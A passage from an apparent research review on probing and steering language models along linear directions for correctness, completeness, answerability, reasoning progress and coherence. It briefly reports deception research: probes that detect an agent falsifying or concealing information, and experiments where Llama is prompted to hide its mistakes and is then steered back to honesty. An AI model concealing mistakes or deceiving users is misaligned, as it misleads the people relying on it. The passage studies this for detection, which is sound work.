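Other studies have found similar gaps. Miglani and colleagues cite Roy and colleagues, whose directions detected signs of hallucination but couldn't correct it, and Basu and colleagues, who found much the same in medical triage. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies by Tan and colleagues (2024) and Braun and colleagues (2025) showing that steering vectors for other behaviours can also be unreliable.

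These results suggest steering against a particular error or habit instead of toward correctness as a whole. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) did this for type annotations, the labels in a program that state what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or text. Models often predict the wrong type when a program looks unfamiliar. Steering corrected such errors in five models and worked better than putting examples in the prompt. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models already have a sound mechanism for predicting types, but that unfamiliar programs often fail to activate it. Nwadike and colleagues also cite studies in which curbing a reasoning model's repeated reflection and changes of approach improved its accuracy.

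A correctness probe can also be useful without steering. Zhang and colleagues used probes to check a model's answers partway through its reasoning and decide when it could stop. Their setup allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem, and parts of their analysis left out attempts that hadn't finished within that limit. When Nwadike and colleagues repeated the setup with a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2025 AIME, 56.7 percent of the attempts exceeded the limit.

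## Is completeness represented as a direction?

No published experiment appears to have isolated a direction for completeness, meaning that a response includes everything the request requires. Researchers have found directions for related properties, such as whether a passage contains the answer to a question and how far a model has got through its reasoning. But a response can still be incomplete when the passage contains the answer and the model has finished reasoning.

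People use "complete" to mean at least three things. Suppose someone gives a model a museum's web page and asks when the museum opens, what a ticket costs and where to park. The answer has full coverage if it addresses all three questions. The model has finished if it has nothing more to write, even if it never mentioned parking. The request is answerable if the web page contains all three facts, whether or not the model uses them. The person asking needs full coverage, which is the sense with the least evidence for a direction.

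### Omissions

Most work on omissions uses the text or the model's output probabilities. An omission leaves no words to inspect, so *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) keeps the summary fixed, replaces one fact in the source with others of the same type, and measures how much the summary's log probability per token changes. If a meeting transcript gives a budget of 40,000 euros and the summary repeats that figure, the summary should become much less likely once the transcript says 70,000. If the summary leaves the budget out, the replacement should make little difference. The paper tests this with four open models on 80 matched pairs of summaries, where one summary covers a fact and the other omits it. The method doesn't look for a direction, but someone could use the same pairs to find one.

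Completeness is also hard to label separately from other qualities. HelpSteer's guidelines make coverage part of correctness, so a direction fitted to its correctness scores can't isolate coverage. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, requires judging whether each sentence in the record belongs in the summary and whether the summary includes it. The first judgement depends on clinical importance, so a direction fitted to such labels could represent how important a fact is instead of whether the summary covers it. This problem is smaller when the request lists what the reply must include. *InferPriv* (2026) uses a language model to check a reply against each required item, and counts the reply as complete only if it satisfies all of them.

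*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) comes closer to the question, because it uses hidden states to predict what an answer will leave out. Probes predicted which of five ingredients a model would avoid in each dish. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient is right 77.4 percent of the time. The best probe, a small neural network at layer 24 of 32, was right 83.8 percent of the time, making 28 percent fewer errors. Most of that gain came from a minority of the ingredients, and asking the model directly was more accurate than any probe. The model also left ingredients out because of its own constraints, not because it overlooked part of a request.

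Concealment is another kind of omission. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained linear probes to detect when an AI agent falsifies, conceals or equivocates, and reports an AUROC of 0.943 for the three combined. But most of the positive examples were falsifications, so this result is little evidence that the probes detect withheld information. Even a probe that detects concealment may miss accidental omissions, because concealing a fact requires knowing it, whereas a model that forgets to mention parking may have nothing in its hidden states that marks the omission.

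*AbsenceBench* (2025) gives some reason to expect such a blind spot. It tested whether models could tell which parts of a document were missing. They did poorly, and even worse when fewer parts were missing, but they did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. The paper's hypothesis is that attention handles absence poorly because a gap has no token to attend to. Newer models may do better. But if the hypothesis is right, a completeness direction would require the model to work out which parts of the request it has covered, because it can't attend to a missing part.

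### Following instructions

Some instructions ask for coverage directly, for example by listing keywords that a text must contain. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction. The probes' AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model, on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but close to chance on new types of instruction. This is evidence against a general direction for doing everything a request requires, at least in those models, because such a direction should have worked on the new types too.

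Steering along the direction improved the models' success slightly. In one example, the original résumé contained only one of three required keywords, and the steered version contained all three. A completeness vector should produce this kind of change, but this is only one example. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction depended more on how the prompt was phrased than on how hard the task or the instruction was. The probe may therefore have detected prompts that the model handles well, rather than whether the answer meets them.

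*RealControlBench* (2026) tests directions for particular instructions. It compares prompts that are identical except for one instruction, such as a length limit or an exact phrase to include, and checks whether the resulting direction can replace the instruction on new questions. Such a direction would represent what the instruction asks for rather than completeness in general, so each missing item would need its own direction. According to *SAIF* (2025), even steering toward a single instruction works best with several features at once, and the output sometimes follows the instruction only in part.

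There may also be no single best layer for finding how a model represents instructions to include something. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) masked prompts at different depths of a model and scored how well the output met each constraint. Scores for inclusion rose gradually from layer to layer. The experiment used only 69 prompts and measured outputs rather than directions, but it suggests searching for a coverage direction in more than one layer.

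### Does the passage contain the answer?

The best evidence for a direction related to completeness concerns answerability. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B a passage and a question, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They used four datasets, each with 1,200 examples for finding directions, 800 for choosing among them and 2,000 for testing. Half of the examples in each set were unanswerable.

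They computed a difference in means between unanswerable and answerable examples at every layer, and at each of the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. To choose one, they added each candidate to the hidden state and measured the average of

log P("un") − log(1 − P("un"))

where "un" is the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the direction that raised this score most, which was always near the middle of the model.

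The direction's F1 score averaged 83.7 percent for Llama and 82.4 percent for Gemma on test examples from the dataset used to fit it. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of cases found, averaged here over answerable and unanswerable examples. Logistic regression did slightly better, at 86.5 and 87.8 percent. But on datasets not used for fitting, logistic regression found 30.2 percent fewer unanswerable questions on average, while the direction found only 7.4 percent fewer. When the threshold was reset for each dataset, a direction fitted to another dataset scored only 2.6 percent lower on average than one fitted to the dataset itself.

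MuSiQue was the only dataset on which logistic regression transferred better. Its questions combine facts from several paragraphs, such as a person's birthplace and the county it lies in, and the unanswerable versions replace at least one necessary paragraph. The passage can therefore contain some of the needed facts but not all, such as the birthplace without the county. Passages with partial information may be harder to place along the direction, although MuSiQue differs from the other datasets in other ways too.

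The directions also worked fairly well on SelfAware, where questions lack an answer for reasons such as subjectivity or scientific disagreement (F1 of 71 to 79 percent with a new threshold). They did worse on questions that rest on a false assumption (59 to 62 percent). When Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors by hand, they attributed 26 to wrong labels and 53 to the direction itself.

Steering toward "unanswerable" made the models decline 96.8 percent of the unanswerable questions, but also 95.2 percent of the answerable ones. Steering the other way reduced these figures to 19.4 and 2.0 percent. Steering toward "unanswerable" could have made the models judge even sufficient passages to be insufficient, or it could have only made them more inclined to write that word. Lavi and colleagues selected the direction for making the word more likely, which favours the second explanation. Measuring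 the models' activations along the direction on prompts that don't mention abstaining would help to distinguish the two.

Either way, the direction concerns what the model has been given. It could help prevent one kind of incomplete answer, where the model fails to detect that the page has no information about parking, but it wouldn't identify an answer that leaves out parking when the page describes it.

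### How long will the answer be?

Models also carry information about the length of an answer before they start writing it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, recorded models' hidden states on prompts, let the models answer, and trained probes to predict the number of tokens in each answer from those states. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. In the chat models, predicted lengths correlated strongly with actual lengths, even when the probes were trained on one set of prompts and tested on another. Correlations were weaker in the base models.

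The chat models were much worse at stating in advance how long their answers would be, so the hidden states contained information that the models didn't put into words. This is the opposite of the result with ingredients. Some of that information may come from the question alone, since anyone can guess that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will get a longer answer than a request for a date.

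The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and their performance levelled off at about 16 hidden units. A probe with one hidden unit can only use the hidden state's position along one direction. If 16 units predict length better than one, a single direction probably doesn't capture all the information about length in the hidden state. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether changing this information changes the length of the answer.

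### How close is the model to the end?

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for progress in two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before giving an answer. The models were versions of Qwen and Llama with 32 and 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each solved mathematics problems, and every token of the thinking got its relative position as a label:

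p = j / N

where j is the token's place in the sequence and N is the total number of tokens. They then fitted a vector θ so that θ · h came as close as possible to p. On held-out problems, this "progress vector" predicted the position well, and a small neural network did no better. The error was low for both short and long stretches of thinking, so the vector can't just be counting tokens. Predicted progress also tended to drop when the model started to check its answer by another method.

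A model can complete a task well before it finishes thinking. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step at which the right answer appeared. The median was 32.7 percent of the way through the thinking in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and 42.7 percent in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Many tokens labelled as less than half finished would therefore come after the model had already reached the right answer. A better label might be the "reasoning completion point" in *Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025), which marks the end of the stage where models typically reach the right answer. The paper describes finding this point by querying the model after each sentence or by tracking the probability of the token that ends the thinking.

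Eisenstadt and colleagues also steered with the progress vector by adding αθ at the last layer. The table shows results for the Qwen model on MATH-500 when they cut responses off after 512 or 2,048 tokens. Wrong answers are the answered problems minus the correct ones.

| Method | Right, 512 | Wrong, 512 | Right, 2,048 | Wrong, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36 | 2 | 278 | 2 |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 | 6 | 284 | 12 |
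| Prompt asking for concise reasoning | 53 | 6 | 316 | 5 |
| Prompt and steering | 148 | 12 | 300 | 37 |

With the tight limit, steering nearly tripled the number of right answers, because more responses reached an answer before the cut-off. With the looser limit, it added 6 right answers and 10 wrong ones. When combined with the prompt, it lowered right answers from 316 to 300 and raised the share of wrong ones from 1.6 to 11.0 percent. These figures don't support Eisenstadt and colleagues' claim that the gains came without a higher error rate. They are consistent with a vector that makes the model stop sooner, whether or not it has solved the problem.

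The choice of layer suggests a simple way for this to happen. After the last layer, the model only has to score the possible next tokens with the matrix W_U. Apart from the effect of normalisation, adding αθ there changes those scores by

α W_U θ

at every step. Steering therefore amounts to favouring some words and discouraging others by a fixed amount. If "Wait" is among the discouraged words, the thinking gets shorter. Eisenstadt and colleagues take the shortening as evidence that the model uses the vector to control its reasoning, but a fixed preference among words could produce it too. Their baselines were prompts and picking the shortest of five samples, so they don't show how much a random vector of the same length would have done.

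They say the vector can also slow reasoning down, but they report results only for positive values of α. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports both effects. Its vector, built from a long and a short line of reasoning on the same problem, lengthened or shortened the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* similarly steers between slow and fast thinking. Both groups set out to control length or speed, and neither claims to have found a completeness direction.

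A single direction may not fully capture progress either. Rufail, Huang and colleagues report in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* that hidden states in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen trace one full turn of a periodic path over a chain of reasoning. If the path were a pure circle, the position along a fixed direction would be proportional to cos(2πp − φ), where p is the fraction of the chain completed and φ is a constant that depends on the direction. With φ = 0, the value is the same a quarter and three quarters of the way through. A linear probe could still track progress if the path also advances steadily along another axis, as a helix does.

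### A test that controls for length

An answer that covers more is usually longer, so a direction fitted to complete and incomplete answers may mostly encode length. Suppose completeness adds a vector k to the hidden state and each extra word adds a vector l. If complete answers average 150 words and incomplete ones 100, the difference in means is

v = k + 50l

and the second term could easily be the larger. Cutting off the end of a complete answer to make an incomplete one would add another problem. One text would then stop abruptly, and the direction could mark whether the answer had ended.

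A fairer pair has two finished answers of equal length. Take the request "When does the museum open, how much is a ticket, and where can I park?" and these answers, each 16 words long:

- Answer A: "The museum opens at ten. A ticket costs twelve euros. You can park behind the building."
- Answer B: "The museum opens at ten every day except Monday. A ticket costs twelve euros for adults."

Answer A covers all three parts, while Answer B covers two of them in more detail and leaves out parking. If the answers also have the same number of tokens, a direction that only measured length couldn't separate them. But A has three sentences and B has two, so a direction fitted to many pairs like this one could still reflect sentence count or the subject of the last sentence.

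One way to remove these cues is to use each answer twice, with a second request for which B is the complete one:

| Request | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening time, price, parking | Complete | Leaves out parking |
| Opening time, closing day, price | Leaves out the closing day | Complete |

The direction is then the average hidden state of the two complete combinations minus the average of the two incomplete ones. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a vector for the request, a vector for the answer, and +k if the answer is complete or −k if it isn't. Each request and each answer appears once on both sides of the subtraction, so their vectors cancel:

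v = ½[(r₁ + a + k) + (r₂ + b + k)] − ½[(r₁ + b − k) + (r₂ + a − k)] = 2k

Here r₁ and r₂ are the requests, and a and b are the answers. Length, sentence count and subject matter belong to the answer, so they cancel. Writing the answers in advance also keeps the instructions the same. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) instead tells a model to deceive by omission, so a direction based on such examples could represent the instruction to deceive.

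In the crossed design, only the incomplete answers contain something that nobody asked for, so the direction could still measure relevance instead of completeness. A test set should include complete answers with an unnecessary extra sentence, and incomplete answers that elaborate only on the parts requested. It should also include short complete answers and long incomplete ones, on which a direction's AUROC would be close to 0 if it measures length and close to 1 if it measures coverage.

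Steering experiments need a similar control for response length. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes InfoBench, a test that breaks each instruction into separate requirements and measures the share that a response meets. A researcher could steer a model on these instructions under a fixed word limit and compare its scores with those from random vectors of the same magnitude. If the vector raised the score only without the word limit, it might just be making the model write more.

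## Is coherence represented as a direction, and why does steering damage it?

Linear probes can often detect from a model's hidden states that a sentence contradicts an earlier part of a story. But the evidence comes from small sets of texts, and the probes may be detecting surprising text instead of incoherence. Steering toward other properties, such as honesty, often makes text less coherent, probably because a large push gives the later layers hidden states unlike those they received in training. Adapting the push to each hidden state avoids some of the damage.

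### Fluency, connection and consistency

A text can be incoherent in its wording, in the links between its sentences, or in its logic. "Here some the common the Here Here" isn't fluent. "The museum opens at ten. Copper conducts electricity. My aunt sold her boat." is fluent, but its sentences are unrelated. "Mary never eats meat. For lunch she had a cheeseburger." is fluent and stays on one subject but contradicts itself. A direction that detects one of these failures may not detect the others. Researchers who probe for coherence tend to study contradictions, while those who steer models tend to measure fluency.

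The easiest distinction to find is between real text and gibberish. *Coherence vs Relevance Geometry*, a post that an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected, reports that a linear probe perfectly separated real text from random noise in Pythia-160m, a very small model, in an experiment with 126 samples. The post also reports finding no direction for whether a text is relevant to the problem at hand. That test was probably faulty, because the relevance probes had AUROCs of 0.07 to 0.23, and a probe with nothing to detect should score about 0.5.

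### Mary orders a cheeseburger

Psychologists who study reading use pairs of stories that differ only in whether a later sentence contradicts an earlier passage. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave 25 such pairs to six models. Eighteen came from a study of human readers, and the researchers wrote the other seven with Claude's help. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but only one has already established that she is a vegetarian. The text is identical from the order onward.

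They trained some linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the offending sentence and others on the hidden state at the last token of the story. They kept both versions of each story in the same test group, so a probe couldn't learn a story's details from one version and use them on the other. The table compares the probes with two other ways of telling the versions apart, using either the probability the model assigns to the offending sentence or the model's own judgment of the story. All figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50.

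| Model | Probe at the offending sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Improbability of the sentence | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 88.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 84.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 73.7 |

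The probe can't rely on the wording of the offending sentence, which is the same in both versions. But the sentence's hidden state also carries information about the earlier text, so the probe could be detecting something else that the contradictory versions may share there, such as a strict habit or rule. Training a probe just before the offending sentence, where neither version contains a contradiction yet, would test for this. The sample is also small, at 50 stories, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points.

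A more serious concern is that the probes may detect surprise rather than incoherence. All six models assigned the offending sentence a lower probability in the contradictory version, and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama this probability alone separated the versions as well as the probe did. Contradictions are usually surprising, but so are some coherent events, such as Mary winning the lottery on her way to lunch. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that separating surprise from incoherence would require stories with unexpected but coherent events.

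Accuracy was much lower at the end of the story. The models may no longer represent the contradiction by then, or the information may stay at the sentence that introduces it, where later tokens can still retrieve it through attention. In that case, adding a question about consistency after the story might help, as a similar closing instruction did for Ichmoukhamedov and Martens' truth probes.

When the researchers asked for a coherence rating from 1 to 7, most models gave similar scores to the coherent and contradictory versions of a story. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 6.63 for coherent stories and 6.61 for contradictory ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the largest gap, averaging 6.47 and 4.61. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help, and the reasoning models sometimes flagged details that were consistent.

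De Langis and colleagues conclude from this contrast that models may register a contradiction internally without being able to report it. Part of the contrast comes from an uneven comparison, since the researchers chose the sentence for the probe, while the model had to find it. Probes at the end of the story averaged 70 percent accuracy, and the models' verdicts averaged 67 percent. In two models, the verdict was more accurate than that probe.

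Fifteen of the contradictions concern a character's traits, like Mary's diet, and the other ten concern the setting, like wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant. Probes generally did better on settings, and de Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what a story has established. The perplexities provide little support for this. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the original 18 pairs, a contradiction nearly doubled the sentence's perplexity in both cases, from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings. Training a probe on one kind of contradiction and testing it on the other would better test whether a single direction covers both.

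### When a repeated word makes nonsense seem coherent

Human readers sometimes overlook a contradiction because a matching word appeared earlier. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, looked for the same illusion in language models that can read Dutch. In one set of texts, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" makes sense only if she has eaten an apple before:

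| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | "Again" an apple |
|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | coherent |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | coherent |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | incoherent, but seems coherent |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | incoherent |

The models assigned "apple" a lower probability with each row down the table. Mentioning an apple that Megan didn't eat therefore made "apple" more probable in the incoherent text, though still less probable than in a coherent one.

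The researchers then trained a linear probe to identify which of the four kinds of text a medium-sized Dutch version of GPT-2 had read. It was right 71.88 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because they report the training round with the best score on only about 30 test texts. Most errors confused coherent texts with those that only seem coherent.

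This pattern suggests that the probe relies partly on whether "apple" has appeared before. A coherence direction should separate the top two rows from the bottom two, while a direction for repeated words would separate the bottom row from the rest. The two middle rows make the most informative comparison. Both mention one apple that could match the later one, so a probe could separate them only by detecting what Megan ate.

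Takmaz and colleagues also switched off 25 attention heads that had spread their attention differently in the two incoherent texts. This changed the probability the model gave "apple" in the three texts that mentioned an apple earlier, but not in the fourth. The same heads therefore seem to contribute to both real and illusory coherence, possibly by retrieving the earlier word.

Neither de Langis and colleagues nor Takmaz and colleagues added a coherence vector to test whether a model would write more coherent text, so it isn't clear that the models use what the probes detect. In the steering experiments that measure coherence most closely, researchers steer the model toward some other property while trying to keep its text coherent.

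### What steering costs

A steering vector can bring out the intended property and still ruin the text. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed perplexity-normalized effect size, a score that weighs how strongly a vector brings out a concept against how much it harms fluency. They tried it on five concepts in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral. Truthfulness was fairly easy to steer, humour took a lot of tuning, and steering for appropriateness failed because the concept became confused with compliance. The most accurate probes didn't always give the best steering vectors, and other researchers later found the same for correctness.

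Perplexity is a poor guide to contradictions, however. Suppose a contradiction doubles the perplexity of one sentence, as it nearly did in the stories about traits and settings, in a reply with 20 sentences of equal length. Because perplexity is the exponential of an average, the perplexity of the whole reply rises only by a factor of

2^(1/20) ≈ 1.035

or 3.5 percent. Repetitive text can even have low perplexity, since a model that has just written the same phrase several times usually expects it again.

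In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours, from typing double spaces to imitating Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with difference-in-means vectors at strengths of 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

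As the steering strength increased, the behaviour first became stronger and then weaker. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and were close to zero at the highest strengths. The averages cover all trials, but Bas and Novak don't make clear which strengths those trials used. If they included strengths that destroyed the text, the averages overstate the damage from steering at a well-chosen strength.

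Steering brought out personality traits slightly better than prompting did in the same model (90.8 against 87.9), but it was far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie.

Vectors built from more examples allowed stronger steering before the text broke down. A difference in means from a few examples contains more random error, and multiplying the vector multiplies the error too.

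### Why a large push garbles text

During training, each layer learns to process the hidden states that earlier layers normally produce. Adding a large multiple of a direction can create a hidden state unlike any of these, and training doesn't determine how later layers will process it.

Rescaling may cause some of the damage. Llama, Qwen and many other models rescale hidden states between layers, so a large push shrinks the rest of the hidden state. The leftover from a false statement had the same effect in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model. If the original hidden state has length 10, a push of length 5 at right angles to it shrinks the original part to 89 percent of its usual size, and a right-angle push of length 50 shrinks it to 20 percent. With a very strong push, the next layer receives nearly the same input whatever the text is about, which would help explain why relevance falls along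 with coherence.

Damage can also build up in longer texts, because each new token depends on the ones the model has already produced. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, show a reply from a small Gemma model they steered with MERA, an earlier method. The reply begins normally with "Here are some common", then breaks down into fragments and repetitions of "Here". They note that strong steering is less risky when the model produces only one token.

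They attribute such collapses to excessive strength, but their figures only partly support this. In two experiments on the same Gemma model, MERA used an average strength of 0.28. Perplexity was 18.10 when the target behaviour concerned refusals, but only 3.92 when it concerned a preference for immediate rewards. The strength multiplies a different vector in each experiment, so equal strengths can shift the hidden states by different amounts. Measuring how far the hidden states moved outside their usual range would test the explanation more directly.

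### Keeping hidden states in their usual range

In-Distribution Steering chooses a separate strength for each token and layer. Vogels and colleagues start by collecting hidden states from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. They keep only the principal components that account for 40 percent of the variance, and measure how far a hidden state x lies from this group by its Mahalanobis distance:

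d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the group's mean and Σ its covariance matrix, so distances count in standard deviations. They set a limit that 95 percent of the group fall within, then use the largest α that keeps h + αv inside it. If no α can bring the hidden state inside, they use the one that brings it closest. They steer only at layers where v separates the desired behaviour from its absence reasonably well.

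For example, take a group centred at (5, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 along both axes, a limit of 2, and v = (1, 0):

| Before | α | After |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | (7, 0) |
| (4.5, 0) | 2.5 | (7, 0) |
| (1, 1.2) | 5.6 | (6.6, 1.2) |
| (1, 3) | 4 | (5, 3) |

Hidden states that start at different points on the first axis end up at the same edge of the group. The state at 1.2 on the second axis has less room to move, so it stops earlier. The state at 3 can't get inside the limit, so it stops level with the centre. One weakness is that Vogels and colleagues fit the group to the last token of each prompt but also steer the reply's tokens, whose usual range may be different.

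They compared four methods on three behaviours in open-ended text, using six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their steering score is the share of failures that steering corrects. If the desired behaviour rises from 40 to 70 percent of replies, for instance, steering has corrected half of the failures and the score is 0.5. If steering makes matters worse, the score is negative and gives the share of good replies it spoiled. These are averages over the six models:

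| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Difference in means × 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Difference in means × 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering had the strongest effect, with perplexity only slightly above that of the fixed-strength methods. On refusal, though, adding the difference in means did nearly as well (0.84 against 0.86) and gave lower perplexity (5.1 against 5.8). Most of In-Distribution Steering's advantage came from other behaviours, such as the preference for immediate rewards, where it scored 0.52 against 0.05. A fixed strength of 1 was evidently enough for refusal but too weak for immediate rewards, and Vogels and colleagues tried no fixed strength above 1.5. Their method's main benefit may therefore be that the same settings work for many behaviours without tuning.

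### Moving hidden states to a target

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a simpler rule that depends only on a hidden state's position along the direction. Logistic regression gives them a direction v of length one and a threshold m. If a token's position ρ = h · v is below the threshold, they move it to a target s, and otherwise they leave it alone:

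h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m

h′ = h otherwise

Suppose the threshold is 4 and the target is 5. A hidden state at 1 moves to 5, and one at 4.5 stays where it is because it is already above the threshold. A fixed shift of 4 would also move the first to 5, but it would move the second to 8.5. Herbster and colleagues also tried reflecting hidden states across the threshold. This moves a state at 1 to 7 but one at 3.9 only to 4.1, so states that are nearly acceptable hardly move.

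They tested the three methods on Llama-3.3-70B by giving it system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive toward people in distress, then steering it toward honesty or compassion. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the intended property and for coherence. The table also shows percent accuracy on MMLU exam questions, as a check on general ability.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
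|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2 | 81 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | not tested | 25 | 88 | not tested |
| Fixed shift | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Shift to a target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Reflection | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

All three methods restored much of the honesty and compassion with little loss of coherence. Coherence stayed high partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept it at or above 90 percent of its level with a good prompt.

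The methods differed more in longer conversations. Over ten turns of steering toward compassion, coherence declined with the fixed shift but not with the other two methods. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 percent with the fixed shift, rose less with the target method, and stayed stable with reflection.

The target method's worst result was losing 16 points on MMLU when steering toward honesty. Herbster and colleagues trace this to the honesty threshold. In Llama, tokens from ordinary exam questions often fall below it, so the method steers them even though they have nothing to do with lying. Truth probes have the same weakness when researchers apply a threshold to new material. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved general ability under honesty steering, but the fixed shift raised honesty to 80, compared with 66 for the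 target method, with about the same coherence.

The targets themselves complicate the idea that text breaks down once hidden states leave their usual range. Herbster and colleagues set the target at

s = μ₊ + ασ₊

where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positions of honest or compassionate replies. Their best setting for honesty in Llama was α = 36, so the target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. The positions they used were averages over whole replies, though, which vary much less than individual tokens. If tokens varied independently, averaging over 400 of them would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of 20, and 36 would become 1.8 at the level of single tokens. Real tokens in a reply aren't independent, so the true figure is probably larger. Without the spread of individual tokens, one can't tell how far outside the usual range these targets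 lie.

MERA, which produced the garbled replies in Vogels and colleagues' experiments, also moves hidden states to a target. Its strength is

α = max(0, (λ − v · h) / |v|²)

which raises v · h to exactly λ whenever it is lower. But Vogels and colleagues calibrated λ on a set of spam messages and reused it for all the other behaviours, while Herbster and colleagues calculated each target from examples of the behaviour itself. They also steered only one layer. The success of this kind of steering therefore seems to depend heavily on where the target comes from and how many layers the researchers change.

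The coherence scores in Herbster and colleagues' experiments cover fluency, organisation, grammar and relevance, so steered text could still score well if Mary is a vegetarian in one paragraph and is served a cheeseburger in the next. Asking the judge model to look for contradictions might not be enough, since four of the six models that de Langis and colleagues tested rated contradictory stories less than a point below coherent ones. A newer judge may do better, and researchers could check this on such story pairs before using it to score steered text.

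## Is it one direction, several, or a region?

Within one kind of text, a single direction separates correct from incorrect answers about as well as any more complicated shape tried so far. The best direction often differs between kinds of text, so the number of directions found depends on which texts are included. Language models represent some features along curves, but no experiment has yet shown that steering a model toward correctness along a curve works better than steering it in a straight line.

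### The nearer of two averages

Correct answers could cluster in a region of latent space, or correctness could be a displacement that leads from wrong to right from any starting point. Under the first view, a researcher might classify a new answer by whether its hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers, μ₊, or for incorrect ones, μ₋. Under the second, the researcher would measure the hidden state's position along the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, and compare it with a threshold.

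These turn out to be the same classifier. The squared distance from a hidden state h to an average μ is

‖h − μ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h · μ + ‖μ‖²

and ‖h‖² cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other:

‖h − μ₋‖² − ‖h − μ₊‖² = 2h · (μ₊ − μ₋) + ‖μ₋‖² − ‖μ₊‖²

The last two terms don't depend on h, so h is nearer to the correct average exactly when its dot product with μ₊ − μ₋ is above (‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)/2, the dot product's value at the midpoint between the averages. The nearest-average rule therefore uses only h's position along one direction, so a high score for it can't show that correctness is a region.

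The rule therefore makes the same mistake as the threshold in the toy example with topics A and B. It classifies the false statement on topic B as true, because that statement is closer to the true statement on topic A (squared distance 69) than to the false one (77).

The two views predict different results on new topics. If truth is a region, a hidden state far from both averages should contain little information about truth, whereas a displacement from false to true should be the same even for such states. Truth probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, which supports the displacement view.

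The displacement and region pictures also have different implications for large shifts. In the same example, adding (0, 20, 0) to the false statement on topic A takes it to (5, 19, 0), far above the threshold but 18 units past the true statement. On the displacement picture, the result is a very true statement, while on the region picture, it has overshot the true region. Strong steering garbles text, but this also happens with directions for many other properties, so the limit on steering may have nothing to do with truth.

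### Three to eight dimensions

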